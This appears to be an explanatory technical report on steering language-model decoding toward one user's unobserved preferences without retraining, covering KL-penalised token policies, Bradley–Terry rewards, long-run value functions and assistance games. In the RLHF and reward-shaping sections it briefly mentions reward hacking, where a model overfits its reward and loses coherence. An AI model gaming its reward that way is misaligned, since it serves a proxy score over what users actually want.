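# Test-time alignment of language model decoding to an unobserved user reward

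## Background: next-token distributions, rewards and alignment without retraining

Test-time alignment steers a language model's output toward what people want as the model generates it, without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). In this literature, "alignment" means only fitting output to human preferences, and "test time" means the time after training, when people use the model. In the personalised form of the problem, the preferences belong to one user at one moment. Nobody can observe them directly, so software has to use a substitute, such as a wish the user has stated or the user's choice between two answers.

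### How a language model writes

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token is about four characters long, according to Google Cloud. The model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. At each step it processes all the text so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives every token a probability, and together these probabilities form the next-token distribution. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it picks a token that marks the end.

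Suppose a user asks, "Why does my car battery die in winter?" This is the prompt, s₀. The model has so far produced "Cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery", and this unfinished response is the prefix, s. For simplicity, suppose that only three tokens can come next: a full stop with probability 0.2, a comma with probability 0.5 and the word "and" with probability 0.3. After a comma or "and", the sentence must continue.

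Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, here the comma. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the sentence ends at this point one time in five. Sampling can be adjusted by dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A low temperature brings sampling close to greedy decoding. Changing the temperature makes the output more or less predictable, but it cannot directly favour short answers over long ones.

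Now suppose the user adds "Be concise." A short text like this, which states what the user wants from the answer, is called a preference prompt. With the same prefix, the same model might now give the full stop a probability of 0.6, the comma 0.25 and "and" 0.15. The probabilities without the preference prompt are the base distribution, π_base, and those with it are the preference-conditioned distribution, π_pref.

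Researchers mostly work with the logarithms of these probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. As Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, write it for a query x and a response y:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · π(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Taking logarithms turns this long product of small numbers into a sum. A token's log-probability is zero if the token has probability 1 and negative otherwise. When the user asks for brevity, the log-probability of the full stop rises from −1.61 to −0.51.

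In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to choose actions for reward, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The next-token distribution is a policy in which the situation is the prompt and prefix, and the action is the next token. The distribution ordinarily depends on the model's weights, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Amulet* that software can edit it once the model has produced it, because it is then just a list of numbers. For instance, adding 1.1 to the full stop's logit in the base distribution triples its probability relative to the other two tokens. After rescaling, its probability is 0.43 instead of 0.2, and the model's weights are unchanged.

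### Rewards, choices and distances

How much probability the full stop should gain depends on what the user wants. This is usually expressed as a reward function, which gives each response to a prompt a number that is higher when the response serves the user better. For the battery question, a two-sentence answer might have a reward of 2 and a 300-word essay a reward of 1. We can't observe these numbers directly, but people can compare two answers and pick the one they prefer.

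The Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, links the hidden numbers to the visible choices. It assumes that a person prefers response A to response B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two answers have equal rewards, the user is equally likely to pick either. If the rewards differ by 1, as with the short answer and the essay, the user picks the short answer about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 raises this to 95%. To estimate the rewards from recorded choices, we find the function r that makes those choices most probable by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if r scores the chosen answer one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit below.

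Choices reveal only differences in reward, so rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) uses the known result that two reward functions predict the same choices and lead to the same best policy if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The basic model also treats a person's inconsistency as noise around fixed rewards, so it cannot represent a change in situation that led the user to pick the short answer on Monday and the essay on Friday.

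The last piece of apparatus is a measure of how far an edited distribution has moved from the original. A reward for brevity contains no information about grammar or car batteries, while the model's own distribution contains a good deal, so most methods charge a price for leaving it. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

For the battery example, with π_pref as p and π_base as q, the sum is 0.6·log 3 + 0.25·log ½ + 0.15·log ½ ≈ 0.38. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero. If a method forced the full stop every time, the divergence from π_base would be much larger, at log 5, or about 1.61. Swapping p and q in the first calculation gives 0.33, so KL divergence depends on the order of the distributions and is not a distance in the everyday sense.

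### One reward for everybody

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these parts during training. In the standard procedure described by Xu and colleagues, a base model writes pairs of answers to many prompts, and human labellers mark the better answer in each pair. Developers then fit a reward model to all the choices together, usually by giving the base model an extra layer that outputs one number. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to raise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, where β is the regularisation strength. Liu and colleagues explain that the model hardly changes if β is too large, and that it overfits the reward and loses coherence if β is too small, a failure known as reward hacking. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model, but it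 also fits a single set of weights to a pool of choices.

Pooling labellers' preferences is a problem for a user who wants short answers. If 60 of 100 labellers prefer the long battery answer and 40 prefer the short one, the best Bradley–Terry fit is a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, in favour of the long one. This mild preference may describe none of the labellers, who might all feel strongly one way or the other. Training on this reward pushes the model toward longer answers for everyone.

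Zhang and colleagues give two reasons against the obvious remedy of collecting data from each user and retraining the model. People find it hard to specify what they need, and their needs keep changing with culture, community, context and time, so someone would have to keep repeating the analysis, data collection and training. Xu and colleagues add that when preferences conflict, training methods need a new run for each set of objectives. The reinforcement-learning step is expensive even in a single run, which is the reason *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025; hereafter *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling*) gives for leaving the weights frozen.

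Freezing the weights avoids retraining but adds computation to every response. The method of Liu and colleagues, which blends the logits of an aligned and an unaligned model, doubles the time and memory needed for generation. A company that wants one house style across millions of answers would probably do better to train once. Test-time methods make the most sense when preferences are numerous and short-lived, such as when a user wants a two-line answer about a battery now and a thorough one about a mortgage in the evening.

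### Where the information about the user comes from

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) divides alignment methods into training-time and inference-time methods, and Zhang and colleagues divide the inference-time methods by whether they train a helper model. When the reward is hidden and belongs to one person, it is more useful to sort methods by whether they need a trained reward model, a stated preference, or feedback to learn about that person.

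Some methods guide decoding with a trained reward model. The simplest is best-of-N, which samples N complete responses and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Other methods score candidates for each next token, but Xu and colleagues explain that this is difficult because ordinary reward models learn from complete responses. ARGS (2024) applies them to partial responses, which makes the scores inaccurate. Some others complete the response for every candidate token before scoring it, so ten candidates at each of 200 positions would require 2,000 completions for one answer. Xu and colleagues instead train a reward model that scores individual tokens, and they let each user set weights on dimensions such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Each dimension still needs a reward model trained in advance, so the method can't accommodate a user who cares about something else. All these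 methods also depend on the quality of the scorer. *REAR* (2026) points out that recent work on test-time methods has concentrated on domains such as mathematics and coding, where correctness is easy to verify, whereas the quality of an ordinary response is holistic and can't be verified in the same way.

Some methods use a preference that the user states, such as "Be concise". They run the model with and without that sentence to get the next-token distributions π_pref and π_base, then treat the difference between them as a signal of what the user wants and amplify it. Linear Alignment (Gao et al., 2024) does this in one step, and Amulet does it by repeated optimisation for each token. Neither needs training data or a second model. Both work only if the user can put the preference into words and those words shift the model's predictions in the right direction.

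**Feedback from the user.** Some people recognise a good answer more easily than they can describe one. A method can show such a user two responses, record which one they choose, and estimate the reward from a series of choices, using the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) cites two examples, *T-POP*, which uses online preference feedback, and *Inference-time personalized alignment with a few user preference queries*. This takes patience from the user, who has to read two responses instead of one for each comparison.

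### Access to the probabilities

Best-of-N works with any model that returns text. To change the next-token distribution, software must be able to read the probabilities at every step, ideally for the whole vocabulary, and alter them before a token is sampled. Companies that host the leading models offer less and less of this access.

OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting and any requests for log-probabilities unless they set reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so developers cannot get their log-probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it, but it is less clear how well log-probability requests work in practice. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers who tested several earlier models with reasoning off got the log-probability of the chosen token,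 but often got a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives.

Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software development kit (SDK). According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this route ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns the log-probability field empty. It also ignores "logit_bias", a parameter that adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens.

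Google offered access to token probabilities but withdrew it within a few model generations. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explained how to obtain log-probabilities for up to 20 top alternatives at each step. These twenty tokens often hold most of the probability, so a method could use them, but the token that a preference raises most may not be among them, and reading probabilities does not by itself allow anyone to change them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a post on Google's developer forum, the developer J_Kvt later reported that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. The reply was that this is intentional for all 3.x models. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, that model also ignores custom temperature values.

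Models with public weights have no such limits. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running them, accepts a piece of the user's own code called a "logits processor". vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors* describes how this code receives the raw logits for the entire vocabulary at each step and returns altered ones, from which vLLM samples. A method that compares π_pref with π_base must also run the model a second time on the same prefix, which users can do with these models. Zhang and colleagues tested Amulet on four open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Only the companies that host closed models could apply the same methods to them.

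Customers of a hosted model can still put the preference in the prompt, though the model may not follow it. OpenAI also provides a verbosity setting with the values low, medium and high. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to check whether "Be concise" is still useful, because the newer model is briefer by default and the instruction can make its answers too short.

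## Choosing the best next-token distribution given prompt and prefix

Once software can read and change the next-token probabilities, it needs to know what to change them to. For each token, Zhang and colleagues look for the policy π* that solves

π*(a) = arg max_{π ∈ Π} E_{a ∼ π(· | s, s₀)} [ r(a | s₀, s) ]

Here s₀ is the prompt and s is the prefix, both fixed during the choice, and a is any token in the vocabulary. The latent reward r(a | s₀, s) is higher the better a serves the user's real current preference in that context. The vertical bar means "given", but r is not a probability and can be negative or larger than one. E is the average reward when the software draws the next token from π, or Σₐ π(a)·r(a | s₀, s). Π is the set of all probability distributions over the vocabulary, and "arg max" means the distribution in Π with the highest average reward, not the average itself.

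The unknown in this equation is π, a next-token distribution to replace the one the model has computed for this prefix. In RLHF, the unknown is the model's weights, and the same weights have to be used for every prompt and prefix.

### Without a penalty, one token takes all the probability

Suppose a user wants a short answer to the battery question, and the response so far is "Low temperatures". The next token can be "significantly" with probability 0.6, "can" with probability 0.3 or "reduce" with probability 0.1. All three lead to much the same sentence about the battery's output, but "reduce" does so without an extra word. The latent rewards in this example are 0 for "significantly", 1 for "can" and 2 for "reduce". If the software doesn't change the model's distribution, the average reward is 0.6·0 + 0.3·1 + 0.1·2 = 0.5.

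Under the objective as written, π* gives "reduce" a probability of 1, for an average reward of 2. Any probability on a token with a smaller reward would lower that average. The model's own probabilities don't affect this result. π* would still give "reduce" a probability of 1 if the model had given it 0.0001. If the vocabulary had included an ungrammatical token with a reward of 2.01, π* would have given that token a probability of 1 instead.

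In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) describe the same thing for whole responses and call it distribution collapse. The policy with the highest expected reward produces only the highest-scoring text, or the few texts that tie for the highest score. They stress that this happens even if r captures human preferences perfectly. They also cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising a reward made the output less fluent and less varied.

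Collapse is a problem even when one user wants one answer. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that the single most likely output is often poor, though they acknowledge a case for caring only about the single best output in tasks such as translation. A hidden reward adds a problem that seems more serious, because a rule that puts all the probability on one token needs exact rewards, which nobody has. If the software's estimates for "can" and "reduce" are 1.99 and 2.00, an error of 0.02 can move all the probability from one to the other.

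### Adding a price for leaving the model's distribution

The usual repair is to subtract a KL penalty. Let π_ref be the reference distribution, the one the software has to pay for leaving. It can be the base distribution π_base or the preference-conditioned distribution π_pref. (Amulet's penalty uses π_pref.) The new objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a)·r(a) − β·Σₐ π(a)·log( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

where β is the regularisation strength and r(a) is short for r(a | s₀, s). Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMdoctor*, solve this for a fixed prefix with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. The constraint is that the probabilities add up to one.

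1. Subtract λ·(Σₐ π(a) − 1) from J, where λ is a number still to be found.
2. Take the derivative with respect to the probability of one token and set it to zero: r(a) − β·[ log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) + 1 ] − λ = 0.
3. Solve for the logarithm: log( π(a)/π_ref(a) ) = r(a)/β − 1 − λ/β.
4. Raise *e* to both sides: π(a) = π_ref(a)·exp( r(a)/β )·exp( −1 − λ/β ).

The last factor in step 4 is the same for every token, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. If we call its inverse Z, the result is

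π*(a) = π_ref(a)·exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π_ref(a)·exp( r(a)/β )

To get the best distribution, we multiply each token's old probability by *e* to the power of its reward divided by β, then rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Shen and colleagues add that this solution is unique, because the average reward is linear in π and the penalty term makes J strictly concave, so J has a single peak.

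A second derivation needs no calculus. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, use it for single tokens, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) has it for whole sequences. Substituting π_ref(a)·exp( r(a)/β ) = Z·π*(a) into the objective turns it into

J(π) = β·log Z − β·D_KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* achieves the best possible score, β·log Z, and any other distribution scores lower by exactly β times its divergence from π*. This best score is also useful when we account for later tokens.

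### The same three tokens with a penalty

At β = 1, the weights before rescaling are 0.6·e⁰ = 0.60, 0.3·e¹ ≈ 0.82 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.74. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives probabilities of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At β = 0.5 the exponents double, so the weights are 0.60, 2.22 and 5.46, and the probabilities are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

| | "significantly" (r = 0) | "can" (r = 1) | "reduce" (r = 2) | Average reward | KL from π_ref |
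|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With β = 1, "reduce" has the highest reward but is still not the most likely token. It started at a sixth of the probability of "significantly", and a reward advantage of 2 lifted it above that word, but "can" remains more likely. Always choosing "reduce" would score 2 − 2.30 = −0.30 on the penalised objective, compared with 0.50 for leaving the model unchanged and 0.77 for the optimum.

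The ratio between two tokens shows most clearly what the formula does:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ]·exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Z cancels, and so does any constant added to all the rewards at this prefix. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward. A token with zero probability under the model keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

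Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) scores a token as log π_ref plus w times the reward, where w is 1/β. It describes this as the common form of token-level reward-guided methods, which differ mainly in where the reward comes from. At β = 1, adding 1.1 to the full stop's logit, as in the earlier battery example, is therefore the optimal edit for a user whose reward is 1.1 for a full stop and zero for every other token.

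Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference distribution as the prior belief, exp(r/β) as the evidence about what the user wants, and π* as the belief revised in light of that evidence. Their main argument for this reading is that it separates writing down a distribution that describes the desired behaviour from drawing text from it. For a single token, drawing is easy because Z is a sum over the vocabulary, perhaps 50,000 terms, which a computer adds up almost instantly. The distribution could still misdescribe the desired behaviour.

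### How hard to push

As β grows, π* approaches π_ref. As β shrinks toward zero, all the probability moves to the tokens with the highest reward, and if several tie, it is split among them in proportion to their probabilities under π_ref. Shen and colleagues point out that when the reward is the log-probability from a smaller helper model, a small enough β makes the large model output the helper's most likely token, so its performance can't exceed the helper's.

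A moderate β can still favour a response the user likes less. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give an example with two whole responses to a political question, to which the same formula applies. The model gives a left-leaning response with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user prefers the neutral response, which has a utility of 2, to the left-leaning one, which has a utility of 1. At β = 1, the penalised optimum gives the neutral response a probability of only 0.23, so the user still gets the left-leaning one about three times in four, even though the reward is the user's true utility.

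Their remedy is to exaggerate the difference between rewards. If the software uses rewards of 0 and 3 in place of 1 and 2, the probability of the neutral response rises to 0.69 and the user's average utility rises from 1.23 to 1.69. With two responses, this is the same as keeping the true utilities and lowering β to a third of its value, because the rewards affect the policy only through their difference divided by β. This equivalence doesn't hold with many responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and some cap, the user does best when responses above a threshold that depends on the prompt get the full cap and those below it get 0. They keep the cap because very large rewards move the policy far from the model and make reward hacking more likely.

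So the KL-penalised optimum is the best policy for a compromise between the user's reward and the model's existing probabilities, and that compromise can be poor if the model strongly favours tokens that the user's reward scores low. Using π_pref as the reference helps. If "Be concise" has already raised the probability of "reduce" from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward doesn't need to raise it as much.

### One token at a time, or the whole response

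Everything so far concerns a single token, but a response has hundreds, and each one limits what can follow. Zhang and colleagues contrast their approach with methods such as RLHF, which treat decoding as a Markov decision process, the standard model of a sequence of choices made to maximise the total reward over all steps. Amulet instead treats every token as a separate optimisation problem.

The earlier prefix, "Cold slows the chemical reactions in the battery", shows what can go wrong. Token A is a full stop and token B is a comma. The full stop looks concise and gets a reward of 0.6 now. But the answer hasn't yet explained why the car won't start, so the model has to begin another sentence and can get at most 0.1 later. The comma gets only 0.4 now, but it allows "so it can't turn the engine over", which finishes the explanation and gets a later reward of 0.9.

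| | Reward now | Best reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A (full stop) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Token B (comma) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The one-step rule chooses A because its immediate reward is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, but A leads to the worse response. A KL penalty doesn't fix this. Suppose the model gives A and B equal probability, β is 0.2, and the model would continue in the best way without any steering. The one-step formula then gives A a probability of 0.73. Replacing the immediate rewards with the total rewards gives B a probability of 0.95.

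The problem is more extreme with an ordinary reward model, which scores only complete responses. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) and Mudgal and colleagues both turn this score into token rewards by giving the whole score to the end marker and zero to every other token. If the one-step rule used these rewards, all tokens but the end marker would tie at zero. The rule could make the response stop earlier or later but could not influence the words.

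There is also a way to avoid the issue, which is to treat the complete response as one enormous action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that the original derivation of DPO does this. The solution has the form we already know, with the prompt s₀ and a whole response y:

π*(y | s₀) = π_ref(y | s₀)·exp( r(s₀, y)/β ) / Z(s₀)

This formula accounts for the whole response, but Z(s₀) is now a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, far too many to sum over. We also still need to work out what the formula implies for the next token.

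### Long-run value

The answer comes from working backwards. At the last step there is no later, so the one-step solution is correct there, and the best achievable score is β·log Z. That score is what it is worth to arrive at that prefix. One step earlier, the worth of a token is its own reward plus the worth of the prefix it leads to. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, write this as a set of equations to solve from the end of the response to the beginning:

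- V(s) = 0 if the response is complete
- Q(s, a) = r(a | s₀, s) + V(s + a), where s + a is the prefix with token a added
- π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s)·exp( Q(s, a)/β ) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σₐ π_ref(a | s)·exp( Q(s, a)/β )
- V(s) = β·log Z(s)

The long-run value Q of a token is the reward expected from choosing it now and continuing optimally, minus the KL penalties for later tokens. Q excludes the current token's penalty because the formula for π* already accounts for it. V is the value of a prefix before the next token is chosen.

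The third line is the one-step solution with Q in place of r, and it gives the optimum for the whole response. Multiplying the token probabilities along a response confirms this. Each step contributes π_ref·exp( (Q − V)/β ), where Q is the token's reward plus the next prefix's V. That V cancels against the one subtracted at the next step, so the product is the model's probability for the whole response times exp( (total reward − V(s₀))/β ), which is the whole-response formula.

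Because adding a token to a prefix has only one possible outcome, Zhou and colleagues can also write Q without any recursion:

Q(s, a) = β·log E_ref[ exp( R/β ) | s, a ]

R is the total reward from token a to the end of the response. E_ref averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the response. The exponential gives high-reward endings more weight than low-reward ones, and β controls how much more.

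An example from Zhou and colleagues shows why the weighting matters. The first token leads to either a left or a right branch. The left branch always ends with a reward of 0.1. On the right branch, the unsteered model gets a reward of 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. The plain average favours the left branch, 0.1 to 0.05. But software that steers the first token will also steer the later ones, so after going right it can steer toward the reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the formula gives the right branch a value of 0.70, which is almost exactly the reward of 1 minus the penalty for forcing a 5% event, 0.1·log 20 ≈ 0.30.

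At β = 1 the penalty for forcing the good ending is too large, so the same branch is worth only 0.08 and going left is correct. A token's long-run value therefore depends on how far the software is allowed to depart from the model later.

This is also why papers can mean different things by "the value function". Mudgal and colleagues use the plain average over the model's own continuations, which is 0.05 in the example, and note that their token-by-token formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. Chakraborty and colleagues define Q by the best continuation, with no penalty on later tokens, so the right branch has value 1. Zhou and colleagues' formula approaches the plain average as β grows and the value of the best possible ending as β approaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues include β·log π_ref in their Q, so π_ref doesn't appear separately in their formula for the policy,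 but the policy is the same.

### When a per-token reward already looks ahead

The equations show that the one-step rule is right for the whole response exactly when, at every prefix, r(a | s₀, s) equals Q(s, a) up to a constant that is the same for all tokens. This holds, for example, when the choice of token has no effect on later rewards. A preference for British spelling comes close, since writing "colour" hardly changes the rewards available in the rest of the answer. Under a preference for concision, the choice of token does affect later rewards, as the example of the full stop and the comma showed. For preferences like that, the per-token objective is correct only if r already includes the long-run value.

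Such an r always exists. Rafailov and colleagues use a known result on reward shaping, which is that adding Φ(s + a) − Φ(s) to each token's reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any function Φ of the prefix. If Φ is V, the new reward is Q(s, a) − V(s), and the one-step rule is always correct for it. In the example, this moves the 0.9 for finishing the explanation to the earlier comma that made it possible. The reward is now 0.7 for token A and 1.3 for token B, both minus the same constant, and zero for the tokens after them.

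Such a reward is hard to tell from the others because, when a user compares two finished answers, the Bradley–Terry model depends only on each answer's total reward. Giving a full stop 0.6 and the next token 0.1 predicts the same choices as giving the full stop 0.7 and the next token 0. Comparisons of complete responses therefore can't show how to divide the credit among the tokens, and training may divide it badly. Shen and colleagues argue that reward models which spread one score over a whole response can give high rewards to neutral words such as "and" or "the" so that the total comes out right.

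Rafailov and colleagues show that if a policy is optimal for some reward, then β times the log of its probability over the reference probability is exactly Q − V. The log-ratio of a perfectly trained model to its reference would therefore already divide the reward correctly among tokens, accounting for each token's effect on what follows. Amulet also builds its signal from a log-ratio, comparing the model with and without the preference prompt. If adding "Be concise" changed the model's predictions as perfect training for brevity would, treating each token separately would lose nothing. This possibility is the best defence of the per-token approach, though nothing guarantees that a sentence in the prompt has this effect.

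### The missing number

In principle, the optimal distribution can be computed. Given r for a single step, this takes one multiplication per token and a sum over the vocabulary. Optimizing for the whole response requires Q, which takes much more computation. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because their Q depends on how the optimal policy would finish the response, and that is the policy we are trying to find. The formula of Zhou and colleagues avoids this circularity by averaging over the reference model's continuations. There are far too many continuations to list, so methods in this family estimate Q by sampling or train a second model to predict it.

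More computation can improve those estimates, but every formula here, from the one-step rule to the definition of Q, also contains r, which no one can evaluate. Every method therefore has to use a proxy for r. By the ratio formula, if the proxy overrates one token by 1, that token's odds relative to every other token are too high by a factor of e^(1/β), about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 0.5. A smaller β lets a user's preference outweigh the model's original probabilities, but it also amplifies the proxy's errors.

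## What the unobserved reward is assumed to represent

Software can compute or look up everything in the next-token objective except r, which Zhang and colleagues define as "the latent reward function that reflects the real current user preference". This definition assumes that a single number can rank all the options, and that the number is specific to this user, rather than a population, and to this moment. Because r appears in a formula for the next token, single tokens must have rewards too. Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can obtain r itself, so something the user writes or chooses has to reveal enough of it. Any of these assumptions can be false while the others are true.

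### When each assumption fails

If a single number ranks all the options, then for any two, either one is better or they are exactly equal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a choice where neither seems right. Someone has to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. This person may think neither option is better without thinking they are equal. If the options were equal, adding a hundred dollars to one would make it better, and it probably wouldn't. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people had such gaps. A method that maximises one number will still push the answer toward one of the countries.

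The same authors give the best reply, which is that a single number represents people's trade-offs well in narrow decisions without a sharp dilemma. When people want help with mathematics homework, for example, they usually know how much correctness they would trade for brevity. Most preference prompts, including "Be concise", involve decisions of this kind.

Even with only one user, the reward can also represent other people's preferences. A model learns how to respond to "Be concise" from text by many writers, who didn't all mean the same thing by "concise". A user who means "no jargon" will get fewer words. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable.

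A preference signal stops being current when the user's needs change. Suppose a user asks for concise answers while cooking and, an hour later in the same conversation, describes chest pain. The preference prompt is unchanged, but the user now wants every relevant detail. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests a harder case, in which an event in the user's life implies a new preference that the user has not yet stated.

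Token rewards are an odd way to represent what a user wants, because people don't have opinions about most tokens. Nobody can say whether "bank" was a good word in the first line of a joke until the last line uses its other meaning. A suitable token reward does exist, as the previous section explained, but that is a weak condition. *From r to Q* shows that the logits of any language model are the optimal long-run values for some token reward r, so even a model that ignores the user completely is optimal for some r. Alignment to the user therefore depends on the further assumption that the r in use is the user's.

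Finally, a user's prompt or choice may not reveal the reward. Zhang and colleagues reject retraining partly because people find it hard to specify what they need, yet their method, Amulet, relies on users to state their preferences directly. These positions are compatible if people find it easier to say what they want from one answer than what they want in general, which seems plausible. But short instructions still go wrong. For example, a user who writes "Be concise" to cut padding may also lose a warning about connecting jump leads in the wrong order.

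### Other things a hidden reward can mean

Much of the alignment literature refers to an unobserved reward, but the term covers different quantities. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the hidden reward of a complete response is whatever number accounts for how often people choose that response over others. The model does not require the chosen response to have benefited the person.

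Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, use a simpler hidden reward, which is 1 if a response is good and 0 if it is bad. A prompt can have many good responses. The training data consist of prompts, several responses to each, and a record of which responses were acceptable. Their learnability theorem concerns rewards of this kind. A binary reward fits a request for a gluten-free recipe or for code that has to pass a test, but it fits "Be concise" poorly, because no single length separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones and there is no reason to treat all acceptable lengths alike. Putting a binary reward into the KL-penalised formula multiplies the odds of every good response against every bad one by e^(1/β) but leaves the odds among the good responses unchanged, so which good response the user gets still depends on the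 model's original probabilities.

The third meaning comes from assistance games, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues introduced as a formal definition of value alignment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state of the world (not a prefix, as elsewhere in this report), aᴴ and aᴿ are their actions, and θ is a parameter that represents what the human cares about. Only the human observes θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of strategies in which the robot needs only the current state and these probabilities to choose its actions.

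In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. The human slightly prefers staples (θ = 0.49), and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ from 0 to 1.

1. If the human thinks only about the first round, two staples are the best choice, worth 1.02 against 1.00 for one of each.
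2. A robot that takes this choice at face value concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human.
3. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The human gains 4.1 in the second round by giving up 0.02 in the first. The human's actions are evidence about the goal, but how to interpret them depends on why the human chose them.

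The same is true of a preference prompt. A user with a slight preference for short answers and a user who can't stand long ones may both type "Be concise". A third may type "Be extremely concise" only because earlier answers were too long and a milder request didn't help. Software that treats the words as the goal and amplifies their effect is like the robot that makes 90 staples. Software built on an assistance game would infer which preferences could have led someone to write those words and hedge between them. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states explicitly that the human's best action depends on what the robot already believes, because those beliefs may affect what the robot does next.

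| | Value of the hidden reward | What has a reward | Evidence about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet | Any number | A token, given prompt and prefix | A stated preference |
| Bradley–Terry model | Any number, up to a constant for each prompt | A complete response | Choices between two responses |
| Hanneke and colleagues | 0 or 1 | A complete response | Sets of acceptable responses |
| Assistance game | Any number, fixed by θ | A state and both players' actions | Anything the human does |

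Assistance games drop the assumption that a prompt directly states the reward, but the original definition still assumes that θ doesn't change and that the human knows it from the start.

### What choices leave undetermined

Even unlimited comparisons by one user would not determine r completely, because choices reveal only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. These differences are enough to pick among answers to one prompt, but not to compare rewards across prompts. If the two battery answers have rewards of 2 and 1, and two answers about a mortgage have rewards of −5 and −6, the user picks the better answer 73% of the time in both cases, so the choices don't reveal that both mortgage answers are useless. If the user instead rated each answer as good or bad, the ratings would reveal this, and the software could ask the user a question rather than give either answer.

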